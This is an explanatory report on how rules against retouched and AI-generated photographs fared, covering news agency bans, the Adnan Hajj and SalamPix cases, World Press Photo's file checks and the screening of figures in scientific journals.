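# How well rules on retouched photographs predicted the harms of new image technology

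## Altered photographs, the rules about them, and how to judge a forecast

An altered photograph is one that someone has changed after it was taken, beyond the ordinary adjustments of developing and printing. People have altered photographs for almost as long as photography has existed, for reasons ranging from flattering a sitter to deceiving the public. Over the past few decades, news agencies, advertising regulators and legislatures have written rules about the practice, often in response to a new editing tool. Each rule rests on a forecast of the harm that altered pictures would do without it. Many of those forecasts are now old enough to compare with what happened.

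### How people alter photographs

Retouching means changing parts of an existing photograph. In a swimsuit advertisement shot on a beach, for example, a technician might narrow the model's waist and smooth her skin. Compositing means joining parts of different photographs into one picture, such as replacing the grey sky behind her with a blue one from another photograph. Cloning means copying one area of a photograph over another to add or hide something, such as covering a litter bin with a patch of sand from the foreground.

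The advertisement is invented, but its techniques all had real counterparts in the 1980s. *Photographs that lie* (Lasica, 1989) collected these for American newspaper readers. *National Geographic* moved one of the pyramids at Giza in a photograph to fit a vertical cover. Magazines such as *Time* combined people photographed on different occasions into what looked like a single shot. At the *Asbury Park Press*, a New Jersey newspaper, an editor removed a man from a news photograph and filled the gap with a cloned piece of wall.

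Now suppose that the next season, instead of photographing a woman on a beach, someone at the swimsuit company types a description into a program, which produces a picture of a person who does not exist. This is an AI-generated picture, meaning one that a trained model (software that has learned from a very large number of existing pictures) produced with no original photograph of the scene. Synthetic media are pictures, video or sound that AI generated or substantially altered. A deepfake is synthetic media that makes a real person appear to do or say something they did not.

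In practice these categories are harder to separate. The IPTC, the news industry's standards body, keeps a list of codes that record how a picture was made. *Digital Source Type* has separate entries for camera capture, human editing with non-generative tools, composites, editing with generative AI, and creation with generative AI. In 2024 the list gained an entry for cameras that automatically merge several frames into one, as phones often do. Strictly speaking, that is compositing, although the phone's owner only pressed a button. A real photograph in which AI has filled one corner is also hard to classify, but it counts as retouching, however new the tool, because it started from an original photograph of the scene.

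Most of these alterations predate computers. *Faking It* (2012), an exhibition at the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York, traced manipulated photographs back to the 1840s and included nearly every type of alteration now associated with digital pictures, such as slimmer waistlines. According to the Computer History Museum's *Photoshop* exhibit, people working in darkrooms airbrushed prints, overlaid negatives, exposed film twice, or cut pictures up and pasted them together. In the 1980s large publishers bought digital systems such as Scitex for $300,000 to $2 million each, mainly to save money on production, and their editors then discovered how easily the machines could "improve" a picture. Adobe released Photoshop in 1990, and by 1992 photographers and designers had begun to manipulate images at their own desks (Eye, *Photography without film*). Phone apps later let people alter their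 own snapshots before posting them. MacCallum and Widdows (2016), a psychologist and a philosopher writing on beauty ideals in *Altered Images*, saw this change as feeding unrealistic expectations. Since 2022 image generators have let people create pictures without starting from a photograph, and people now make 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools alone, according to the company's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026).

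Until image generators arrived, most of these steps did far more to change who could alter a picture, how fast and at what price than to change what kinds of alteration were possible. Warnings about a new tool were usually about how many pictures would be altered. Digital cameras were a partial exception, because they did away with the negative. Nancy Tobin, art director of the *Asbury Park Press*, told Lasica that without an original print people could rewrite history. The nearest modern equivalent of the negative is the file as the camera recorded it, which an editor can compare with the published picture.

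### Rules and their five parts

The rules fall into three broad types. Some news organisations ban alteration. The Associated Press policy that Nieman Reports published, for example, forbids any change to the content of a photograph. Advertising law on misleading pictures lets an advertiser alter a picture until it misleads buyers about the product. Labelling laws allow alteration but require a disclosure label, a notice on the picture that someone altered or generated it. Israel and France have such laws for advertising photographs of models, while Australia, as MacCallum and Widdows noted, adopted a voluntary code instead.

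All of them have the same five parts: a feared harm, a trigger (the fact that brings the rule into play), a duty, somebody who checks, and a sanction. The swimsuit picture could run into all three types at once. Suppose a newspaper prints it beside a report on the beach, a customer complains about the poster, and the country has a label law. With invented but typical details, the rules would look like this:

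| Part | Newspaper's ban | Law on misleading advertising | Label law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feared harm | Readers stop believing news pictures | Buyers get less than the picture promised | Viewers grow unhappier with their own bodies |
| Trigger | Someone changed the content of the photograph | The picture misleads about the swimsuit | Someone made the body thinner |
| Duty | Keep the picture out of the paper | Withdraw the advertisement | Print a disclosure label |
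| Checker | Picture editors | A regulator acting on complaints | A consumer agency |
| Sanction | Dismissal | A public ruling against the company | A fine |

No inspector can verify that a poster made a teenager miserable, so a legislature picks a trigger that an inspector can verify and hopes that it and the misery occur together. In the label law, the trigger is a thinner body. The narrowed waist therefore requires a label, but the smoothed skin, the new sky and the missing bin do not. The company would also owe no label for the AI-generated woman of the following season, because she never had another body to make thinner, even though she might affect viewers exactly as the retouched photograph did.

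### Three questions and four outcomes

Judging such a rule requires asking whether the feared harm appeared, whether the rule's trigger covered the harm that did appear, and whether the rule changed what people did or reduced the harm.

How easily we can tell whether a predicted harm appeared depends on how definite the forecast was. George Wedding, director of photography at *The Sacramento Bee*, warned in Lasica's article that the photograph "as a record of fact, may no longer exist in three or four years". The deadline is clear, but the event is much less so. A photograph might stop being a record of fact when courts refuse it as evidence, when readers stop believing it, or when editors say they have lost confidence in it. Anyone checking the forecast has to choose a measure, and that choice can determine whether the forecast counts as correct. A warning only that altered pictures will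 "do damage" is even harder to check, because no event could prove it wrong.

A reader can often tell without statistics whether the trigger covered the harm, by comparing the rule's wording with how the picture was made and who published it. For example, a newsroom's ban does not bind a stranger with a social media account, however well the editors apply it.

Questions about conduct and harm need separate answers. Bennear and Coglianese (2004), in *Evaluating Environmental Policies*, drew the same distinction between outputs and outcomes. A new programme may lead an agency to bring more enforcement actions (outputs) without changing the amount of pollution (the outcome). Under a label law, the printed labels are an output, and the intended outcome is less body dissatisfaction, or unhappiness with one's own body. Psychologists usually measure this with rating scales before and after people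 see pictures. The scores are a proxy for months or years of unhappiness that nobody observed, much as evaluators of rules on toxic chemicals often have to count emissions because illness is too hard to trace.

Comparing a forecast with what happened gives four possible outcomes for any harm. If the harm was foreseen and real, the warning was right, whatever one thinks of the rule that followed. A harm may also be foreseen but turn out to be small or never arrive. It may be real but unforeseen, as it would be if the swimsuit company's pictures hurt people in a way no legislator had mentioned. Or it may be neither foreseen nor real, as with the replaced sky if nobody had feared it and no harm had come of it. This last category belongs in the count because a person who warned of everything would never miss a real harm. The only way to tell that person from a good forecaster is to check which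 warnings came to nothing and which things a careful forecaster rightly did not warn about.

The categories apply to each harm separately, because the same tool can cause one harm that everyone foresaw and another that no one did. A rule can also be well designed for the wrong harm.

### The harm that did not come

"Foreseen but small" is the hardest verdict to reach, because when a feared harm fails to appear, we can't easily tell whether the rule prevented it or it would never have happened anyway. In Marginal Revolution's *The Prophet's Paradox* (2025), the economist Alex Tabarrok described how good warnings lose credit as a result. One of his critics had cited the 1980s alarm about the ozone layer and skin cancer as a disaster that did not happen. Tabarrok answered that one reason was the Montreal Protocol, the treaty under which governments cut the chemicals that destroy ozone.

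The confusion also favours bad warnings. Before 2000, governments and companies feared that computers storing years as two digits would read 2000 as 1900 and fail, and they spent as much as US$500 billion on the problem, known as Y2K. The new year brought only trivial faults, and the officials in charge declared success. Quiggin (2004), in *The Y2K scare*, argued that most of the money was wasted. He wrote that so few people inside the organisations had objected because an absence of trouble "could always be attributed to the success of the remediation program", whereas anyone who had advised waiting and fixing faults as they arose would have been blamed for a failure. Australia spent an estimated A$12 billion, and its 17-page report on the programme did not try to weigh benefits against costs.

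In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter for the European Environment Agency, Hansen and Tickner set a demanding standard for calling a warning a false alarm. Regulators must have acted on a suspected risk, and later science must show with high confidence that the risk did not exist. Of 88 supposed false alarms about health and the environment, four met the standard. In about a third, the risk was real. In another third, the evidence was still unsettled, and critics had mistaken a lack of evidence of harm for evidence of safety. The count is low partly because the standard excludes every poorly studied case. Still, the same caution applies to photographs. If no harm is reported after a ban, that does not yet show the warning was false. Four kinds of evidence can help show whether it was.

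Dates are the easiest evidence to check. If a harm was already absent or shrinking before a rule took effect, the rule is a poor explanation for its absence later. Quiggin used dates in this way against the Y2K programmes. Many organisations began their 2000 financial year during 1999, and the consultancy Gartner expected 35 per cent of failures to occur in that year. Some of those organisations were poorly prepared, yet no critical system was reported to have failed. The method's weakness is that people often change course before a law takes effect. *Using natural experiments to evaluate population health and health system interventions* (Craig, Campbell and colleagues, 2025), a British guide to judging policies from events that researchers do not control, cites work on whether public debate about a sugary drinks tax in Barbados had itself helped to cut sales. A magazine might likewise stop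 retouching its models to look thinner while parliament was still debating a law.

Compliance counts show whether a rule had any chance of working. If almost no advertisers obeyed a label law, it can hardly have prevented much. High compliance is weaker evidence that a rule worked, because people may fully obey a rule that has no effect. If a country has no labelled posters, every advertiser may be ignoring the law, or every advertiser may have stopped slimming bodies to avoid the label. Someone has to look at the original files to find out which.

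Comparing places with and without the rule can help show whether it worked, but the Y2K dispute shows how quickly such comparisons become contentious. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and much of Eastern Europe did almost nothing, yet neither suffered noticeably. Quiggin took this as strong evidence that the danger had been slight. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* argued the opposite, that software fixes had spread worldwide and the countries that prepared had protected those that did not. Quiggin had already answered a version of this argument. If safety required engineers to check vast numbers of individual devices, he wrote, no country could have got it from abroad. The effects of rules on pictures could spread across borders far more easily. A fashion house that shoots one campaign for six countries may follow the strictest law in all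 of them, and a comparison between neighbours would then show no difference even if the law had worked.

Places also differ in ways that have nothing to do with the rule. Bennear and Coglianese describe the economist Michael Greenstone's study of American counties that faced stricter regulation because they had breached the federal limit on sulphur dioxide. Pollution fell faster there than elsewhere, but after Greenstone adjusted for income, employment, population and other differences, the effect of the regulation was small and generally not statistically significant. A sounder design compares trends as well as places. When Scotland set a minimum price for alcohol in 2018, researchers compared alcohol-related deaths and hospital admissions there and in England, which had no such policy, before and after the change. Craig and colleagues caution that a comparable place can be difficult to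 find.

Experiments avoid that difficulty by assigning the treatment at random, so that the groups should not differ systematically in anything else. Bennear and Coglianese call this the best approach but say it is rare, perhaps unknown, in environmental policy. Labels on pictures are unusually well suited to it. A researcher can show the swimsuit poster with a label to one group and without a label to another, then compare their body dissatisfaction. This tests the label's effect but not whether advertisers would print it. It also measures the effect of a single viewing, whereas MacCallum and Widdows point out that the influence of such images is cumulative and depends on social and cultural context. Researchers cannot run experiments on some of the largest fears, such as a whole country losing its trust in photographs, because they cannot assign the treatment.

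## News agency bans on altered photographs

News agencies sell text and pictures to newspapers, broadcasters and websites, so one altered photograph can appear in many publications at once. Their rules are real-world versions of the newspaper's ban in the swimsuit example. The Associated Press (AP) wrote down its rule on digital alteration in 1990, the year Adobe released Photoshop.

### What the codes forbid

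AP's 1990 memo, published in Nieman Reports, dealt with the "electronic darkroom", the computer system that was replacing chemical printing. It prohibited changes to a photograph's content and allowed only what printers had long done by hand: cropping, dodging (lightening part of a picture), burning (darkening part of one) and toning (adjusting the range of light and dark). AP's *Telling the Story*, a later statement of the agency's standards, keeps these rules and adds detail. Staff may not digitally alter any element, except to remove dust on the camera's sensor or scratches on a scanned print or negative. They may adjust tone and colour only as far as clear and accurate reproduction requires. They may not blur a background, darken it until it vanishes, or remove "red eye", the glow that a flash leaves in people's pupils.

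Reuters sets out a similar rule tool by tool. Sterile Eye's 2011 blog post *Rules of Manipulation* reproduces the agency's list, which bars the airbrush, the paint tool and any cloning except to remove dust. A Reuters editor told CBS News that the agency had "zero tolerance" for using the cloning tool to remove, move, replicate or add anything in a picture.

The code of the National Press Photographers Association, the American professional body, is less strict than AP's rule. According to the copy in CUNY's *Photo Ethics*, a page from a New York journalism school, photographers must not manipulate images in any way that can "mislead viewers or misrepresent subjects". Cloning a litter bin out of a beach scene breaks AP's rule even if it misleads nobody, whereas the photographers' code requires someone to decide whether the missing bin matters. An agency whose editors have minutes to approve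 a picture has good reason to prefer a rule that doesn't require that decision.

Picture editors check photographs mostly by eye. *The Integrity of the Image* (Campbell, 2014), a study for World Press Photo, which runs a well-known photojournalism contest, described a system that relied largely on trust. Publications trusted the agencies that supplied them, and editors trusted photographers with a good record. When something looked odd, an editor might ask a colleague to open the file and see how the photographer had made it. Agence France-Presse (AFP) was the only organisation Campbell came across that ran forensic software in-house.

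A staff photographer who changes the content of a picture can expect to be dismissed, and a freelancer can expect to get no more work from the agency. The agency also sends its clients a kill notice, an instruction to stop using the picture.

### Adnan Hajj, August 2006

On Saturday 5 August 2006, during the war between Israel and Hezbollah, Reuters sent its clients a photograph of smoke over Beirut's suburbs after an Israeli air raid. The photographer, Adnan Hajj, a freelancer who had worked for Reuters from 1993 to 2003 and again since April 2005, had cloned the smoke to make it thicker. Charles Johnson began posting about the picture on his blog, Little Green Footballs, the same day. He pointed out that real smoke does not form repeating symmetrical patterns, as CJR's *Reuters Takes a Hit in the War on the MSM* (2006) recounted. By Sunday Reuters had withdrawn the picture and dropped Hajj.

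The Reuters desk had missed the same patterns. Garry Hershorn, a Reuters photo editor, told NPR that the picture had "slipped through the system". He said an editor had looked at it, coded it and sent it to clients. Bob Bodman, then picture editor of the *Telegraph*, said an amateur could have done better.

On Monday Reuters announced that Hajj had altered another photograph, dated 2 August, of an Israeli F-16 fighter over Nabatiyeh in southern Lebanon. The plane had dropped one flare, but the published picture showed three. Reuters credited its own inquiry with the discovery, while others credited bloggers. The agency then removed all 920 of Hajj's photographs from its database. Tom Szlukovenyi, its global picture editor, said most of those checked so far were genuine and the removal was a precaution, according to Press Gazette's *Reuters says second Lebanon picture was faked* (2006).

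Hajj denied altering the F-16 picture and said he had spoiled the smoke picture by accident while cleaning off dust marks in bad light. EPUK's *Reuters reveal fallout of Hajj controversy* (2007) reported that Reuters's investigation concluded he had acted deliberately, but for "aesthetic, not political" reasons. Several bloggers had assumed that he was working for Hezbollah's cause. Reuters could act without settling his motive because the ban on changing content applied whatever the reason.

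The affair exposed a weakness in Reuters's checking rather than a gap in its rule. David Schlesinger, who became Reuters's editor-in-chief the following January, told Snoddy (2007) in an interview in *How to save the face of a venerable news organisation* that such alteration had "always been explicitly a sacking offence". Hajj normally sent his pictures through an editor in Beirut, but during the war Reuters let photographers file straight to its global desk to get pictures out faster. Hajj filed 43 pictures that way after 12 July, including both altered photographs.

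Reuters therefore changed who reviewed pictures and where they were edited. Within days it ordered the most senior editor on the global desk to review every photograph from the Middle East. By January 2007 it had dismissed a senior picture editor for the region and required senior approval for any potentially controversial image. Photographers could do only minor editing in the field, and dust removal moved to picture desks with calibrated, high-resolution screens. The agency also arranged for Adobe's specialists to train its desk editors, according to Reviewed's *Reuters Issues New Photoshop Rules for Photographers*. Reuters also began requiring captions to state the circumstances in which a photographer worked, such as an escorted visit, in response to critics who said that people had staged scenes for the cameras in Lebanon. A ban on altering files does not prevent staging.

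EPUK read parts of the new rules, including the limits on dust removal, as a hint that Reuters may have accepted Hajj's explanation. The limits also make sense as a way to remove an excuse, because photographers who are not supposed to remove dust marks from pictures on a laptop can't say they were doing so when they enlarged a plume of smoke.

Senior staff also examined all the other photographs that Reuters had received from the conflict that August and found no manipulation. But an editor had also examined the altered smoke photograph and approved it, so their finding is less reassuring than it sounds. CJR quoted a blogger who argued that nobody would have noticed the plume if Hajj had altered it well. Any count of known breaches is therefore a minimum, and probably overrepresents clumsy ones.

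### What the ban does to those it binds

Other publishers have been just as strict. In 2003 Brian Walski merged two frames into one picture for the front page of the *Los Angeles Times*, and the paper fired him within a day, according to *A question of trust*, a trade commentary by Paul Melcher in Kaptur. In January 2014 AP "severed ties" with Narciso Contreras, a freelance who had shared in a Pulitzer Prize, over a photograph from Syria that he had digitally altered, according to J-Source, a Canadian journalism site. Campbell named all three photographers and noted that in some such cases the change had hardly affected what the picture meant.

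One reason for such severity over a single picture is that an editor who discovers a fake also has to wonder about everything else the photographer has sent. Reuters had 920 pictures from Hajj. If photographers know that any change of content, however small, will be penalised, editors can accept most pictures on trust. The agencies also fear harm out of proportion to the number of fakes. Campbell's respondents thought that problem pictures were few compared with the volume of news photography, but he argued that even a few could damage the credibility of the rest. Evidence from outside the newsroom is needed to show whether readers did lose trust.

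It is hard to tell whether the ban restrains photographers, because no agency has published a count of alterations before and after adopting one, and Reuters says it never allowed them. The best available comparison is with fashion photography, where Campbell's respondents said there were no policies and the prevailing attitude was that anything goes. Fashion photographers have the same software and alter pictures routinely. This suggests that professional norms matter a good deal, although fashion clients also want altered pictures, and news clients do not.

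### Where the standards agree and where they blur

Campbell's survey is the main evidence on how widely publishers share these norms. He approached 95 people in 19 countries, chiefly senior picture editors at news organisations, agency staff and forensic specialists, and 45 people in 15 countries replied. All of them considered it unacceptable to add or remove content in news and documentary pictures. Few had this rule in writing, and the people he contacted outside North America sent him only two written policies. The rest described unwritten conventions that matched the published codes.

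This agreement between Russian, Indian and American newsrooms is striking, but it is limited evidence. More than half of those he approached did not take part, and editors with lax standards had little reason to volunteer. The survey also recorded what editors said they required, which may differ from what they let through when busy.

The agreement did not extend to toning. Everyone accepted "minor" adjustments and rejected "excessive" ones, but nobody could say where one became the other, only that they judged case by case. Many appealed to what printers used to do in a darkroom, which Campbell thought a poor standard because a skilled printer could fake almost anything there. The definitions were also uneven. Reuters's list gives exact settings for sharpening (300 per cent, radius 0.3, threshold 0), but requires only "subtle" use of the tool for darkening part of a picture.

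Toning can change a picture's meaning even when no object is moved. In 1994 *Time* darkened O.J. Simpson's police photograph for its cover. In 2006 *The Charlotte Observer* fired Patrick Schneider, who had turned the brownish sky behind a fireman bright orange. The paper's guidelines, which appear in Poynter's *Charlotte Observer Photo Correction/Editing Guidelines*, forbid any alteration of colours from the original scene. This rule is hard to apply because only the people present saw the scene, and the colours the camera records are themselves an estimate.

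In November 2015 Reuters tried to leave photographers less room for judgment by telling freelances to stop sending photographs processed from raw files, which hold far more sensor data and allow heavier editing. They were to send only pictures that the camera had saved as JPEGs, the ordinary compressed format, with minimal processing, according to *Reuters raw photos ban worldwide* (2015). An editor can state a rule about file formats much more precisely than a rule against excessive processing. But as Campbell had explained the year before, a JPEG is already a processed picture. The camera's software sets its colour and contrast, and often makes the contrast fairly steep. The rule therefore shifted some of the toning from the photographer to the camera's manufacturer.

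### What the rules now say about AI

Agencies could apply their existing principle to generative AI. Barrett's August 2023 guidance, *Standards around generative AI*, based AP's position on its existing ban. Because AP does not alter elements of its photographs, staff may not use generative AI to add or remove any. AP may send out an AI-generated picture if the picture is itself the subject of a news story and the caption clearly labels it. A later update, covered in America's Newspapers' *AP updates guidance on generative AI standards*, let AP try AI for Spanish translations, summaries and headlines, with journalists editing the results, but did not allow similar trials with photographs.

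Reuters has the same rule. Its editor-in-chief, Alessandra Galloni, told a London conference in March 2026 that the agency does "not generate any visuals, video, or pictures from AI". Reuters does use AI to draft short news items from company press releases (Tobitt, 2026, *News agency bosses at Reuters and PA explain differing ‘red line’*). The difference is easy to defend because an editor can check a drafted item against the press release, but has no real scene against which to check a generated picture of a street in Ukraine.

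Getty Images, which supplies both news and commercial pictures, has a broader ban than AP. Its editorial standards prohibit AI-based post-production tools in editorial pictures, with an exception for conventional retouching of staged portraits. Because the ban depends on the kind of tool, a photographer who used AI only to reduce graininess would, on a plain reading, break the rule. AP's clause applies only if something is added to or removed from the picture.

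Photographers can follow a ban on AI tools only if they know which tools use AI. In November 2026 *The New York Times* told its freelance photographers not to use Photoshop 2027 on assignments for the paper. It said in an email that some features used AI "in ways that may not be apparent to users" and could leave data in the file identifying the photograph as AI-generated. According to *AI labels in Photoshop 2027 and The New York Times' restriction* (2026), Adobe says that its programs add such labels automatically when someone uses certain generative tools, and that users cannot switch them off. As of 24 November Adobe had not answered questions from *The Verge*, the technology site that reported the ban. If ordinary dust removal is one of the affected features, a photographer could fully obey the old content rule and still deliver a file marked as AI-generated.

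### Pictures from outside

All the sanctions described so far apply to people who work for the publisher. Agencies also distribute pictures by people who have never agreed to their codes. An agency can enforce the ban on those pictures only when it decides whether to accept them.

The best-known case involved a family portrait of the Princess of Wales, which Kensington Palace issued on Mother's Day in Britain in March 2024. Everything-PR's *Royal Image Kill* (2026) recounts that AP, Reuters and AFP distributed the photograph, then retracted it because of manipulation. The agencies had no photographer to dismiss, so they could only withdraw the picture. A ban on altered content also applies even when the subject is harmless.

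In 2008, Iran's Revolutionary Guards released a photograph of a missile launch with an extra missile added to hide a misfire. According to Kaptur, AFP distributed the photograph and newspapers worldwide ran it on their front pages, but *The New York Times* exposed the alteration within a day.

The most serious recent breach also involved Iran. In early March 2026, during the US-Israeli war with Iran, the Dutch national agency ANP removed about 1,000 pictures from its database because it suspected that some had been manipulated with AI. They came from the Iranian agency SalamPix, which supplied the French agency Abaca Press. Abaca passed SalamPix pictures on to other agencies, including three German ones, whose clients published them. Baig and Kietzmann (2026) traced this route in *Fact check* and reported that their employer, the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, had also used SalamPix pictures.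 One showed a supposed missile strike in Tehran, with meaningless squiggles in place of writing on a wall and a car. *Der Spiegel* had a forensics firm examine five suspicious pictures. The firm judged three likely to be AI-generated and found traces of an AI image tool in a fourth.

All these agencies had intake rules, but they applied them mainly to suppliers rather than to individual pictures. ANP receives around 60,000 images a day from 129 partner agencies. An editor who gave each picture ten seconds would need about 167 hours to check one day's images, which is the work of 21 people on eight-hour shifts. Agencies therefore vet a supplier once and then trust what it sends, much as editors trust a photographer with a good record. An agency can dismiss a photographer who breaks that trust, but SalamPix stood several contracts away from the newsrooms that printed its pictures. Getty Images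 openly makes the same distinction between photographers and suppliers. Its own photographers must follow its guidelines, while its partners keep their own editorial standards and Getty reserves the right to remove their pictures.

AP's guidance tells staff to look for the original source, run a reverse image search (which finds earlier copies of a picture online) and drop anything they doubt. AFP's *How we work*, which describes its fact-checking, adds that staff may not rely on an AI-detection tool alone. These instructions are sensible for a picture that has already aroused suspicion, but much harder to follow for tens of thousands of others.

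The correction was quick once doubts arose. After a tip from the Belgian agency Belga, ANP ran its own checks, blocked SalamPix and warned the broadcaster RTL, and other agencies sent kill notices. German courts generally let publishers rely on recognised agencies without verifying each item, but a publisher that receives a kill notice must remove the picture promptly. Kaptur argued from this that the system had worked, if only after publication.

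The dates weaken that argument. Deutsche Welle's fact-checkers reviewed SalamPix's older work and found a picture that supposedly showed protesters clashing with security forces in the Iranian city of Mahabad in November 2022. Several people in it had deformed fingers, some of which looked wooden, a common fault in AI-generated pictures of that period. The picture had apparently gone unchallenged for more than three years.

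## Checking the original file

A picture editor usually has only the picture that arrived. World Press Photo, which commissioned Campbell's study, can also check the original, because finalists must hand over the file as the camera recorded it to win a prize. The contest adopted its first rule against manipulation in 2009 and began requiring original files in 2014, according to World Press Photo's *Why manipulation matters*. In 2013, critics had complained that the winning photograph, Paul Hansen's picture of a burial in Gaza, looked too vivid to be real. The organisers stood by it because Hansen had toned a single frame rather than merging several, Columbia Journalism Review reported.

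### How the comparison works

World Press Photo asks entrants who reach the late rounds for their original files. Under its *2026 Contest Judging Procedures*, a raw file is enough, but a photographer who has only JPEGs must send seven frames: the entry, the three before it and the three after. The neighbouring frames matter because anyone can save an edited picture as a new JPEG. Someone who had cloned a litter bin out of the entry would have to clone it out of the other frames too, each perhaps taken from a slightly different angle.

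Two independent analysts then load the entry and the original into Photoshop as separate layers, line them up and switch between them. According to World Press Photo's *How is manipulation detected?*, they also use blending modes, which combine the two layers mathematically. Difference mode, for example, subtracts the colour values of one layer from those of the other. Identical pixels give zero, which appears as black, so a rubbish bin that exists only in the original stands out. The analysts also view the pictures at full size and compare their histograms, which show how many pixels there are at each level of brightness. Sometimes they lighten the original to see what the photographer's darkening has hidden.

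The organisers exclude an entry themselves if the photographer added, removed, moved or distorted anything. If the problem is toning, the jury votes on whether the photographer has hidden significant information or shifted the colours too far from the original. In 2016 and 2017 the jury needed five of seven votes to exclude an entry for toning.

### What the analysts found

In 2014 the contest disqualified 8 per cent of the entries that had reached the final stage. Gary Knight, who chaired the jury, called the changes "materially minute but ethically significant" in British Journal of Photography's *Eight percent of final World Press Photo entries were manipulated and disqualified*. The next year the contest excluded 20 of the 92 entries whose files it had requested, or 22 per cent, the organisers told iMediaEthics for *World Press Photo Entries*. Their later reports also count 20 exclusions,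 but out of 100 entries. So few sports stories survived that the jury awarded two prizes in that category instead of three, TIME reported.

World Press Photo has published technical reports on its contest since 2016. The table draws on *The 2016 Photo Contest* (2016), the 2017 report, *Technical Report 2018 Photo Contest* (2018) and *Technical Report 2024 Contest* (2024). The percentages are calculated from the reports' counts.

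| Contest | Entries checked | Excluded for changed content | Excluded for toning | Total excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 100 | 12 | 8 | 20% |
| 2016 | 174 | 7 | 22 | 17% |
| 2017 | 169 | 14 | 16 | 18% |
| 2018 | 159 | 20 | 4 | 15% |
| 2024 | 141 | 9 | 29 | 27% |

The 2016 report also lists four exclusions for shifted colours, but it is unclear whether the 22 include them. World Press Photo's *Technical Report 2020 Photo Contest* (2020) lists 27 photographers excluded for changed content and six for toning, but omits the number of entries checked.

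Exclusions for toning ranged from about 3 per cent of the entries checked in 2018 to 21 per cent in 2024. Photographers' habits probably did not change that much, but the rule did change. In 2018 it forbade toning that obscured backgrounds, or people and objects in them. By 2020 it covered information anywhere in the picture, but only if the jury judged the change significant. Each year's jury also set its own standard. The 2024 total includes two entries whose photographers had heavily used Denoise, an AI tool that reduces graininess. The organisers held that Denoise adds new information to a picture when used at full strength.

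The figures for changed content should be steadier, because whether an object has been cloned out doesn't depend on who sits on the jury. They ranged from 4 to 13 per cent without a clear trend. Before the 2016 contest, the organisers published videos showing what not to do. The videos drew more than 23,000 views, but some entrants still removed almost exactly the kinds of things they showed. By 2018, four entrants had received a second exclusion and a five-year ban. If the check deterred photographers, these percentages should have fallen, but counts this small can easily double by chance, and the finalists differ from year to year.

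### Finalists and everyday news pictures

iMediaEthics ran its 2015 story under a headline that called a fifth of the finalists' entries faked, and had to correct an earlier version that applied the figure to all entries. Neither reading gives the rate of faking in the news.

Photographers submitted 61,062 pictures to the 2024 contest, but the analysts reviewed only 141 entries, which juries had chosen partly for their visual quality. Choosing on that basis may well favour heavily processed pictures. An entry can also be a story of several pictures, and in 2014 one altered picture was enough to disqualify a whole story, so the share of altered pictures is lower than the share of excluded entries.

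Some contest files also differ from what newspapers printed. In 2016 several photographers said they had mistakenly sent a version prepared for a gallery show, according to TIME's *World Press Photo Finds Fewer Manipulated Entries in This Year's Photojournalism Contest* (2016). The National Press Photographers Association asked whether photographers altered their work daily or only for competitions. Analysts can't tell by comparing an entry with its original file, because they never see the published version. The contest checks are also biased toward missing serious fakes, because a photographer who has faked something important and knows the contest will ask for the original has good reason not to enter.

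The organisers and some jurors also disagreed about whether the excluded photographers meant to deceive. The organisers saw no such attempt in 2015, and in later reports they described the cloned-out items as very small: marks on a body, spots of reflected light, shadows, clutter at the edge of the frame. But Michele McNally, a juror who was then director of photography at *The New York Times*, told Poynter (2015) that the vast majority of that year's cases were "obvious deceptions". She said in British Journal of Photography's *Image manipulation hits World Press Photo* (2015) that some jurors felt photographers were trying to cheat them. The organisers declined to release the pictures or name the photographers, so outsiders couldn't judge.

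The disagreement may be partly about what counts as deception. Someone who removes a distracting shadow wants the jury to believe that the scene was tidier than it was, but this is much less serious than adding a missile to a photograph of a launch. The organisers argued that such small changes showed no intention to mislead the jury about a picture's meaning. That is plausible, but they inferred it from the size of the changes. The safest reading is that the percentages measure how often ambitious professionals broke a strict rule.

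### Figures in scientific journals

Scientific journals began a similar check more than a decade before the contest did. The *Journal of Cell Biology* started taking manuscripts electronically in December 2001, and its managing editor raised the problem of altered digital images the following September in *Figure manipulation* (Rossner, 2002). *Finding the false* (Tompa) recounts that he came upon the problem while reformatting unusable PowerPoint images from an early submission. The journal then began to screen the figures in every manuscript it accepted. Staff adjust the images in Photoshop to bring out signs of tampering and ask for the original data if something looks wrong.

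The publisher's rules, reproduced in the Council of Science Editors' *Digital Images and Misconduct*, are much like AP's. Authors may not enhance, obscure, move, remove or introduce specific features. They may adjust brightness or contrast only across the whole image. They must mark where they have joined pieces of different gels, the slabs in which laboratories separate proteins or DNA into bands. If they can't produce the original data, the journal may revoke its acceptance.

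Rossner estimated that about a fifth of accepted manuscripts had at least one figure that the authors had to remake, and that the vast majority of those authors had acted innocently. *Publication ethics*, from the manuscript-preparation company AJE, puts the share at 25 per cent in the first two years. It puts fraud at 1 per cent of cases, but does not make clear whether that means all manuscripts or only the suspicious ones. The journal does not investigate intent. According to the Royal Society of Biology's *Focus on*, it revokes acceptance when four editors agree that the manipulation calls the paper's conclusions into question.

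The share of manuscripts that needed a figure remade is close to the share of contest entries that were excluded, but the consequences are very different. A biologist who has tidied up a gel can send a corrected figure and still get the paper published, while a photographer who has cloned out a shadow loses the chance of a prize. If World Press Photo had let finalists resubmit a corrected version, many of its exclusions might have looked as routine as the journal's remade figures.

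Published papers give some idea of what happens without such screening. For *The Prevalence of Inappropriate Image Duplication in Biomedical Research Publications*, the microbiologist Elisabeth Bik and her colleagues checked more than 20,000 papers from 40 journals by eye. About one paper in 25 contained an image, or part of one, that had been reused inappropriately. The researchers compared published figures only with each other, so they could not detect a band that an author had erased.

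*Automatic detection of image manipulations in the biomedical literature* reports that the rate in Bik's sample ranged from 0.3 per cent in the *Journal of Cell Biology* to 12.4 per cent in the *International Journal of Oncology*. One would expect this difference if screening worked, but it isn't proof, because the samples for different journals varied greatly in size and Bik found that more frequently cited journals generally had fewer duplications. Screening at one journal also seems to have done little to discourage the practice elsewhere. Rossner told Chemistry World that Bik's numbers were very consistent with those he had publicised for years, which he found somewhat surprising given how openly his journal had announced its checks.

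More journals now use software to search for duplicate images. The American Society for Microbiology runs accepted manuscripts through Imagetwin. A specialist then inspects whatever it flags and confirms any remaining concern with the same Difference mode in Photoshop (*ASM incorporates Imagetwin to address image duplication and preserve scientific accuracy*). During a 12-month pilot, the society screened 2,627 manuscripts and found concerns in 3.9 per cent, according to Journal Metrics. It revoked six acceptances.

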